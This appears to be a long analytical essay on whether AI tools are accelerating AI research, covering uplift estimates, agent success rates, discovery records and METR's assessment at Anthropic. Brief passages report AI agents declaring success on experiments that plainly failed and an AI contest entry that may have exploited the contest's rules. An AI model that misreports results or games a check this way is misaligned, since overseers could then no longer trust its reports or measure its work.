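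Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is plausible for Anthropic in mid-2026, though "above 2" is less certain than the agreement among his models suggests, because they all start from the same count of lines of code. The figure could also be higher. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Code output also rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times early in 2026, and then to 8 times. Wordier code alone is unlikely to explain that rise, since AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began.

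### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of what happens when researchers give real work to AI agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

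The averages cover very different kinds of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for building environments.

| Delegated work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
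| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building things that must fit into a large existing system. A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because watching a training run can take a person many hours without being very hard. People still choose the priorities, and they supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, but the table hardly covers this part of a researcher's work.

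Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This effect can be large. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, at the success rates in the table, and monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, agents would succeed at 36 per cent overall. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and raised monitoring's share to half, the rate would climb to 52 per cent without any improvement in the models.

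The success rates could also understate how much the models improved. OpenAI found in September that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks than before, and the tasks within each time band may also have become harder. The best remedy would be to test old and new models on the same sample of real tasks, but OpenAI's published rates do not come from such a test.

To measure uplift, a success rate also has to be converted into time saved. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the request and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, only slightly less than by hand. At 46 per cent, it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The half hour is an assumption, and checking can take much longer.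 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Agents' running time is an even less direct measure of output. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If an agent's workday produced as much as a person's, a researcher's output would be nearly 7 times what it would be without agents. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, but OpenAI doesn't charge its staff, and heavy use of a free tool is weak evidence of its value.

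OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would give up at most four people to keep its agents values six people with agents as highly as ten without. That implies an uplift of 10/6, or about 1.7, which is within the range of METR's survey. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have pictured losing their least useful colleagues. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power.

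Anthropic's measure, which reached 26 per cent in August, covers all of the company's research work, not just the tasks that staff chose to delegate. The Rundown AI dates the start of the measure's rise, from under 1 per cent, to February rather than March. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Infobae notes that none of the measured tasks ran entirely without people. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

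The index weights tasks by the human time they take, so Amdahl's law applies to it almost directly. If the 26 per cent of work that AI leads took no time, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. An uplift of 2 or more at Anthropic must therefore come largely from the other 74 per cent, where people lead and AI assists. This is quite possible, since an engineer who directs an agent closely can still work several times faster than one who types every line. But it makes the share of work AI leads a poor measure of uplift, because that share could keep rising steeply while uplift rises much less.

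### Nine minutes at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that company records such as OpenAI's contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Google has released a chart like OpenAI's. Naam estimates that the agents' time horizon on real tasks, meaning the length of task they complete with 80 per cent success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

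Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are far longer than the real ones. Among the models METR has tested, the time horizon at 80 per cent success doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so people use a new model's score on the index to estimate its horizon. Naam finds that this method gives about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimates the horizon by a factor of more than a hundred. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply.

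Much of the difference could come from whose working time is measured. METR's benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers. An expert who knows the code may need only a tenth as long, because a newcomer spends hours learning how it fits together. A task that METR would record as five hours could therefore take half an hour for the OpenAI engineer who delegates it. Naam acknowledges this but replies that the gaps are much wider than tenfold. Dividing them by ten still leaves the benchmark estimates three to four times too long, and ten is the top of METR's range. However, OpenAI's September report used an AI system to estimate how long each task would take a person, and it is unclear how well such a system can judge an expert's pace.

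The rest of the gap probably comes from the messy tasks that benchmarks mostly leave out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that tasks at work often depend on one another and that their goals can change halfway through. Lee also shows how imprecise the benchmark figures had become. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent success for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

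Measuring at an 80 per cent success rate also makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeed at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon at the usual 50 per cent is probably around two hours, several times the 16 minutes that Naam reports at 80 per cent. The higher rate is hard to reach when some failures are unrelated to task length. If 15 per cent of requests fail because of a missing permission or a misunderstanding, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks.

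Naam still has good reason to care about reliability. If an agent does five tasks in sequence, each depending on the one before, and gets each right 80 per cent of the time, it gets all five right only about a third of the time. Nobody could leave such an agent alone with a long project. The evidence for a widening gap is weaker, because it covers only a few months and depends on what researchers chose to delegate. If they gave agents harder work as the models improved, the measured horizon would have lagged behind the models' ability.

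An agent with a short horizon can also speed up a researcher substantially, because its failed attempts can still save labour. The three-hour example assumed that every failure was worthless, and an agent with a 46 per cent success rate made the researcher 1.4 times as fast. If a typical failure instead leaves only half the work to do, the average time falls to 0.5 + 0.54 × 1.5 = 1.3 hours, and the researcher is 2.3 times as fast with the same success rate. Such partial help appears to be common. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and the researchers still got work they could use.

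## What AI tools discover and decide without human direction

When OpenAI's agents watch a training run or fix a bug, a person has usually decided that the work was worth doing. If agents can only do this kind of work, people still have to come up with the remaining ideas needed for AGI, however quickly agents can test them. People have much less left to do if agents can also find ideas and choose well among them. The clearest evidence on discovery comes from optimisation (making a program faster or cheaper to run), because a computer can measure every attempt.

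### Faster kernels and training records

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs whose performance can be scored, had made one of Gemini's kernels 23 per cent faster. A kernel is a short program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces. The change cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, a saving worth millions of dollars for a frontier model. But the two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent.

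AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. According to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), the rule recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide.

OpenAI reported a larger gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. Companies often speed up a large model by pairing it with a speculator, a small model that drafts the next few words for the large one to check all at once. OpenAI wrote that Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, and that the resulting improvements made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. The technique is several years old, and launching and monitoring a training run is mostly labour, so AlphaEvolve's smaller gain is better evidence of discovery.

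Researchers can compare AI's contributions with people's in public contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and spring 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, an average of about 4 per cent per record. Cunningham and Shetty count four recent records set with help from AI. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2 per cent. Another merged two operations so that the chip no longer had to write intermediate results to memory, and saved about 0.9 per cent. By contrast, in October 2024 people devised Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's connections, which saved 21 per cent. Developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion connections.

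AI has done better in a similar contest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that a network learns to classify. A system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. The organisers have not acknowledged a later AI entry of 1.83 seconds, which may have exploited the contest's rules.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a less formal test in March 2026. He gave an agent the code that trains a small language model, and over two days it tried about 700 changes, testing each with a training run of about five minutes. It kept around 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had worked on the code himself and missed all of these improvements. He called the gains real but not "ground-breaking", since most adjusted constants. Some changed the random seed, the number that fixes the network's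 starting values. A lucky seed can improve one score without improving the method.

### Public records of discovery

A few good results are not enough to show whether discovery as a whole has sped up. In August 2026 METR published a survey of every public record of discoveries it could find, checking whether the pace had changed from about January 2026. It found that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but it found no clear acceleration in optimisation.

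METR counted the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) that several projects had disclosed, and how many of them were credited at least partly to AI.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
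| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

The credits probably miss a lot of AI use, because few other explanations fit such a sudden rise at so many projects. The new flaws are less serious on average. Among cURL's new flaws, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck recorded 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited rose only 10 per cent. Exploitation can come months after discovery, so that gap may narrow.

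METR looked at five well-known lists of open problems in mathematics. AI had helped to resolve three entries in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample, and one problem and half of another from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians had been resolving just under two problems a year from Green's list, so this was weak evidence of a change. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is little evidence of their worth. The survey's finding of "some" acceleration is now out of date because it came before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

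The seven optimisation series are the part of the survey closest to AI research. Besides the two speed contests, they cover the chess engine Stockfish, the matrix-multiplication exponent, a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and two records of progress on mixed-integer programming, a kind of mathematics that companies use to plan schedules and deliveries. Nobody has broken the compression record since October 2023. Gurobi, a commercial program for mixed-integer problems, got 13 per cent faster in its 2022 release but only 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. Progress on NanoGPT became more regular after September 2025, possibly with help from AI that contestants did not mention, but METR could not tell whether it had sped up. The trend has changed in one of the seven series since the survey, because of OpenAI's October result on the matrix-multiplication exponent, which has no practical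 use yet.

METR had expected more. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and little computing power. One was a kernel used in AlphaFold, which their system made over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. METR suggests four possible explanations for why discovery sped up so unevenly:

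- People may have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities than on using it for anything else.
- Some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models than others.
- AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, especially those about AI itself.
- Some of the records may be too poor to reveal an acceleration.

Low spending does not explain the NanoGPT result very well. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek said that people had used a great many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on the contest, with "not much coming out of it yet". Poor records are an unlikely explanation for the result with the chess engine Stockfish, because a third party tests every new version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. AI companies also have little reason to hide improvements to Stockfish, though perhaps nobody has put much AI effort into finding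 them.

Secrecy is much more plausible for AI research itself. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models gains nothing by telling its competitors. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, since Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. In November OpenAI gave a rare look at its private progress by publishing how well its base models predict unseen text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Results in the public contests showed no comparable leap. But OpenAI could have made that leap with more chips and data as well as with better ideas, so it is evidence of hidden progress but only indirect evidence of hidden discoveries by AI.

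### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty's model helps explain how AI can beat the best known result on problem after problem without speeding up progress for long. The two researchers, both at METR, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but they pick slowly. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the low apples, which are by definition the improvements an agent can find.

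Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let h and a measure how thoroughly people and the agent have searched. The share of apples still on the tree is then

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

The first term covers the low apples, which people and the agent have both been picking, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. More work by the agent shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second.

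Suppose the agent can reach only the low apples, which make up 40 per cent of the total, and people have already picked half the apples at each height. Of the original apples, 20 per cent are still hanging low and 30 per cent high. The agent quickly picks the low ones and then stops. Without it, people would have needed about three-quarters as much work as they had already done to get from 50 per cent remaining to 30 per cent. The agent has therefore saved a lot of labour, but running it for another month adds nothing. When people resume, each month of their work removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as before.

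Most economic models of AI research assume that better tools permanently multiply researchers' productivity or replace researchers altogether. This assumption matters when extrapolating from a success. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent's improvements to a well-studied algorithm, as of March 2026, at between a week and a month of professional work, but running the agent twice does not double that value.

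The model fits the reports of what agents found. The gains in the NanoGPT contest were small, and one of the largest speed-ups on the AlgoTune benchmark made a program 142 times faster, but only by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library. The experts who had set the AlphaFold kernel task said that the AI's strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better". The model may also explain why vulnerabilities are different. The world's software contains so many flaws that a tool that finds only the easy ones can move from program to program for a long time before it runs out, whereas everyone in a speed contest is trying to improve the same program, which people have already searched many times for improvements.

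But a more capable model can reach higher. If the next agent could reach 60 per cent of the apples, and the high ones were evenly spread, it would clear another 10 per cent of the original crop. Progress would come in bursts, one for each new generation of models, and if companies released models often enough, it would look steady. Early in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected such bursts on the problems Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped with about fifty of them and some six hundred remained, and he thought the next big advance in models might help solve "a few more". OpenAI's October release went far beyond that in mathematics as a whole, so the limit Tao described was real but applied only to the models of that spring.

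Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model also leaves out two ways people and agents help each other. Agents speed up people's own search, and people's discoveries can bring new improvements within agents' reach. For example, a new training rule such as Muon has new constants to tune, which agents are good at. Both omissions make the model underestimate AI's contribution. The size of the underestimate depends on how many improvements are shallow, and nobody can count those still to be found.

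### Ceilings and unimproved parts

Even an agent with unlimited reach can improve some parts of AI development only so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed, and so can never become more than twice as fast. Other parts of AI development have no such limit in sight. For example, better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level about 700-fold since 2019.

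A part with plenty of room left can also stop mattering, if the whole depends on another part that AI does not improve. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole, then

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

With A1 and A2 both equal to 1, A is 1/2. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, 1/A falls from 2 to 1.1, and the whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process needed no computation, A would rise only to 1, which doubles the efficiency of the whole. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of working hours.

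This limit does not show in the early gains. While the two processes use equal resources, a 1 per cent improvement in the second makes the whole about half a per cent more efficient. Once the second is ten times as efficient as the first, another 1 per cent adds less than a tenth of a per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one process, the gains lead to better AI, and the better AI improves that process further. The spurt ends when the other process accounts for most of the resources used. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, as in making finished models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of network, where a fair test can require a large training run.

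Rapid progress resumes if AI starts to improve the neglected part as well. The formula also holds only if both processes remain necessary, and a new network design might do without one of them. The transformer overtook earlier language models this way, by removing the need to read a text one word at a time. Such changes depend on someone deciding that an expensive and uncertain idea is worth trying, and the speed contests don't test that skill.

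### Who had the ideas behind OpenAI's models

Researchers call the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing "taste" or "research judgement". In its September report, OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by the stage of research it served: deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and communicating the results. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This is weak evidence about what the agents could do, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program and agents mostly produce what people ask them for.

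For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its two latest models had come from. Infobae gives the fullest account of their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

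Pretraining came first, which is surprising because Cunningham and Shetty had depicted it as the part of AI development where agents would have the most trouble finding improvements. They reasoned that learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Post-training gives quicker feedback. Pretraining may have come first because its researchers used Codex to think with, so the model only had to propose ideas for an expert to judge. In Karpathy's experiment, by contrast, the agent had only its own proposals and a score to work with.

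The interviews are weak evidence. They cover a few people's memories of two models released about two months apart. Credit for an idea that takes shape in conversation is also hard to assign, and researchers may give too much of it to themselves or to a product their employer sells. Still, only the later answers describe a central idea that would not have worked as well, or perhaps at all, without the agent's contribution.

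The same staff value agents highly as labour but are much less happy with their judgement. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. But interviewees complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and some said they had to review agents' work closely before scaling it up. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that staff also thought they were better than the agents at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was sure of being better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

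### Whether models can learn judgement

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested parts of this skill directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave models and human experts pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. The team then trained one model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. That system picked the better idea 77 per cent of the time. On a subset about language processing, it was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the experts.

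The experts did no better than chance, which should lower anyone's opinion of human taste, at least in this form. But the comparison is narrow. Both ideas in each pair had been good enough for somebody to test and publish, so the hopeless ones were already gone, and the experts may have been judging ideas outside their own specialities. The system's accuracy also fell to about 64 per cent on unpublished ideas. And a researcher's hardest choices are seldom between two finished proposals. They include whether to distrust a result that seems too good to be true, or whether to give up on a project after three months.

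In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a chain of six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, and asked it to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper, which passed review at a conference that required AI systems as lead authors. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, drift from the original plan when it proved difficult, and declare success when an experiment had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra also list weak taste in designing experiments among the causes of failure. Four attempts is a very small sample, and companies have since replaced the models several times. But several of the problems they found would spoil a project even if its original idea were excellent.

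Judgement about which experiments to run matters more when each one takes more time and computing power. Agents can do without it when experiments are quick. Karpathy's agent kept only about one change in 35, but each test took just five minutes. Suppose a model could screen the 700 changes beforehand, discarding half of them but keeping 16 of the 20 good ones. Each success would then take about 22 tests on average, a reduction of more than a third, which would save Karpathy about an hour per success. A company whose tests each occupy thousands of chips for a week can't try everything, so even this mediocre screening would be extremely valuable to it. Human researchers therefore still contribute most when experiments are long or need a lot of computing power.

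AI companies also have the data to train models to choose experiments. They keep records of the experiments they have run, including many unpublished failures, and each record pairs an idea with an outcome. A model's predictions of those outcomes can mostly be checked, and Wen and colleagues' result suggests that training on such records can take a model from guessing to predicting better than experts. AI tools will therefore probably catch up with people at choosing the next experiment, perhaps soon. Choosing a direction for years of work is harder to learn from these records, because each company makes only a handful of such choices and never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. People have the same shortage of evidence, and nobody has measured how well they make these choices.

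## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

When AI tools triple a researcher's output, the company's models do not improve three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Measuring the speedup therefore requires measuring the models themselves. OpenAI's figures on pretraining and METR's inquiry at Anthropic both became public in November 2026. Both show faster progress, but they differ on how much of the speedup AI caused.

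### How to find the cause of an acceleration

To test whether the pace of progress has changed, researchers plot scores against dates and check whether one straight line or two lines that meet at a bend describe the data better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used this method and found an acceleration in three of four measures, at about the time developers began to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

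A bend in the trend can mislead when it depends on one model. If a company releases an unusually good model and then returns to its old pace, a line through its recent scores will look steeper for a while, even though its rate of progress hasn't changed. In the spring of 2026, it was reasonable to see Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as a one-time jump of this kind. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, called it a single data point that might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. Only later models could show whether progress had sped up.

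Finding the cause is harder, because no company can repeat the past year without AI tools. Researchers instead check which inputs to AI development, such as chips, staff and data, grew faster after the bend than before it. An input that kept growing at its old rate cannot explain the change. For example, training compute has grown exponentially for years, which helps produce a steady rise in benchmark scores. Compute would have to grow at a higher rate than before to make that rise steeper. Any part of the change that the other inputs don't explain may be due to AI, provided that researchers haven't missed an input.

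That proviso matters, because the pace of AI progress has nearly doubled once before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. AI coding tools were weak then, and METR's trial found that they still slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. The more likely cause is the move to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which roughly coincided with the speedup.

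### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

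METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of those who worked on the project supported the estimate of "about twice", but some disagreed. In April, Anthropic had estimated that the speedup was "well short of" a doubling.

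The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the choices in the analysis.

Three models that Anthropic has not released strengthen the case that AI progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a one-off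 jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models do not fit that explanation. This answers much of Todd's objection, although the evidence is still only a few models from one company over a few months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and guesses that the share is about 80 per cent, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI adds 0.8 and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it. If the new pace is 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, AI adds 0.24 or 1.6. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80 per cent does not apply to the whole year.

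Most of the help came from AI assisting people. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. A lab can therefore double its pace while people still make the main decisions.

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no strong evidence of such a limit in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute (the computing power for testing ideas). But it has little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it got more information.

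### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it submitted a full report of about 100 pages and Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the cuts include most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent and the analysis of possible limits.

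Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would also help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

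Outsiders can examine the index and the general argument, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause. That judgement deserves some weight, since METR was free to state its main conclusions and had previously published a trial in which AI slowed developers down. But much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same documents might have arrived at 50 per cent instead of 80. The doubled pace is therefore better supported than the claim about its cause.

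### Other explanations for Anthropic's pace

Anthropic might simply have been catching up. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders without help from AI, by learning from methods that others have shown to work. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, according to scores listed by Epoch AI and its earlier analysis. That is about 17 points a year. Anthropic had put its own trend at about 13.6 points a year through early 2026. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the index use different benchmarks, but it suggests that Anthropic had been improving more slowly than the field.

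METR's results support the same conclusion. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, part of the doubling comes from a baseline that is too low. If the second is right, the comparison with other developers understates how fast Anthropic has been improving.

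A company should also stop gaining from catching up once it reaches the front. Anthropic's newest internal models are better than any it has released, and they continue the steeper line. The catch-up argument is therefore more convincing for late 2025 than for the autumn of 2026.

Even if the measurements are right, Anthropic may have been unusually slow before, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy uses a more demanding comparison, defining dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. If that fastest stretch was 1.3 times as fast as the average METR used, a pace of 1.9 times the average is only about 1.5 times the fastest stretch. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has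 already passed the policy's threshold, while Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already reached an early warning threshold.

The remaining alternative explanation is spending on other inputs. METR's confident statement covers only training compute, and Anthropic could also have hired more people, bought better data or made a breakthrough. According to Rodriguez's summary, METR replies that such causes may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. A large batch of new data, for instance, should make scores jump, but the effect should then wear off. This is a reasonable argument against any single purchase as the explanation, but it is weaker if the company keeps increasing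 its spending on everything at once. METR's evidence on that point is among the unpublished material.

Spending and AI use are also hard to separate. A company that runs ten times as many coding agents is using more AI, but it is also paying for ten times as much computation. METR would attribute the resulting progress to AI, while an economist might attribute part of it to the much larger budget, and both could be correct. The distinction matters for forecasts because gains from better agents can continue on a fixed budget, whereas gains from running more agents require more money.

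### The uplift that a doubled pace requires

Another way to test METR's conclusion is to ask how much AI would have to help researchers for that conclusion to be true. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the inquiry, treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and faster research raises only algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of the old pace, and compute supplied the rest. If the total pace doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast as before. This factor is 3 if s is one-half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses this range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

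Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 times.

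The match depends on an uplift of 12, which comes from informal Slack polls about the company's best internal model. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code gave a much lower uplift of about 2.5 for mid-2026. With Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would then improve √2.5, or about 1.6, times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. AI would therefore explain well under half of a doubling in the pace of progress.

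Some of this gap may reflect a real change between spring and autumn, since staff reported twice as much uplift in October as a few months before. But the faster pace began in October 2025, when the tools were much weaker than either estimate assumes. Either other causes contributed a lot in the first months, as METR believes, or research labour affects progress more than the square root implies. The calculation suggests that AI contributed less to progress over the past year as a whole than the 80 per cent figure seems to imply.

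### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's record covers one stage of development, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The model's loss measures how badly it does this on average. Researchers calculate the loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training, by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is also called log-perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

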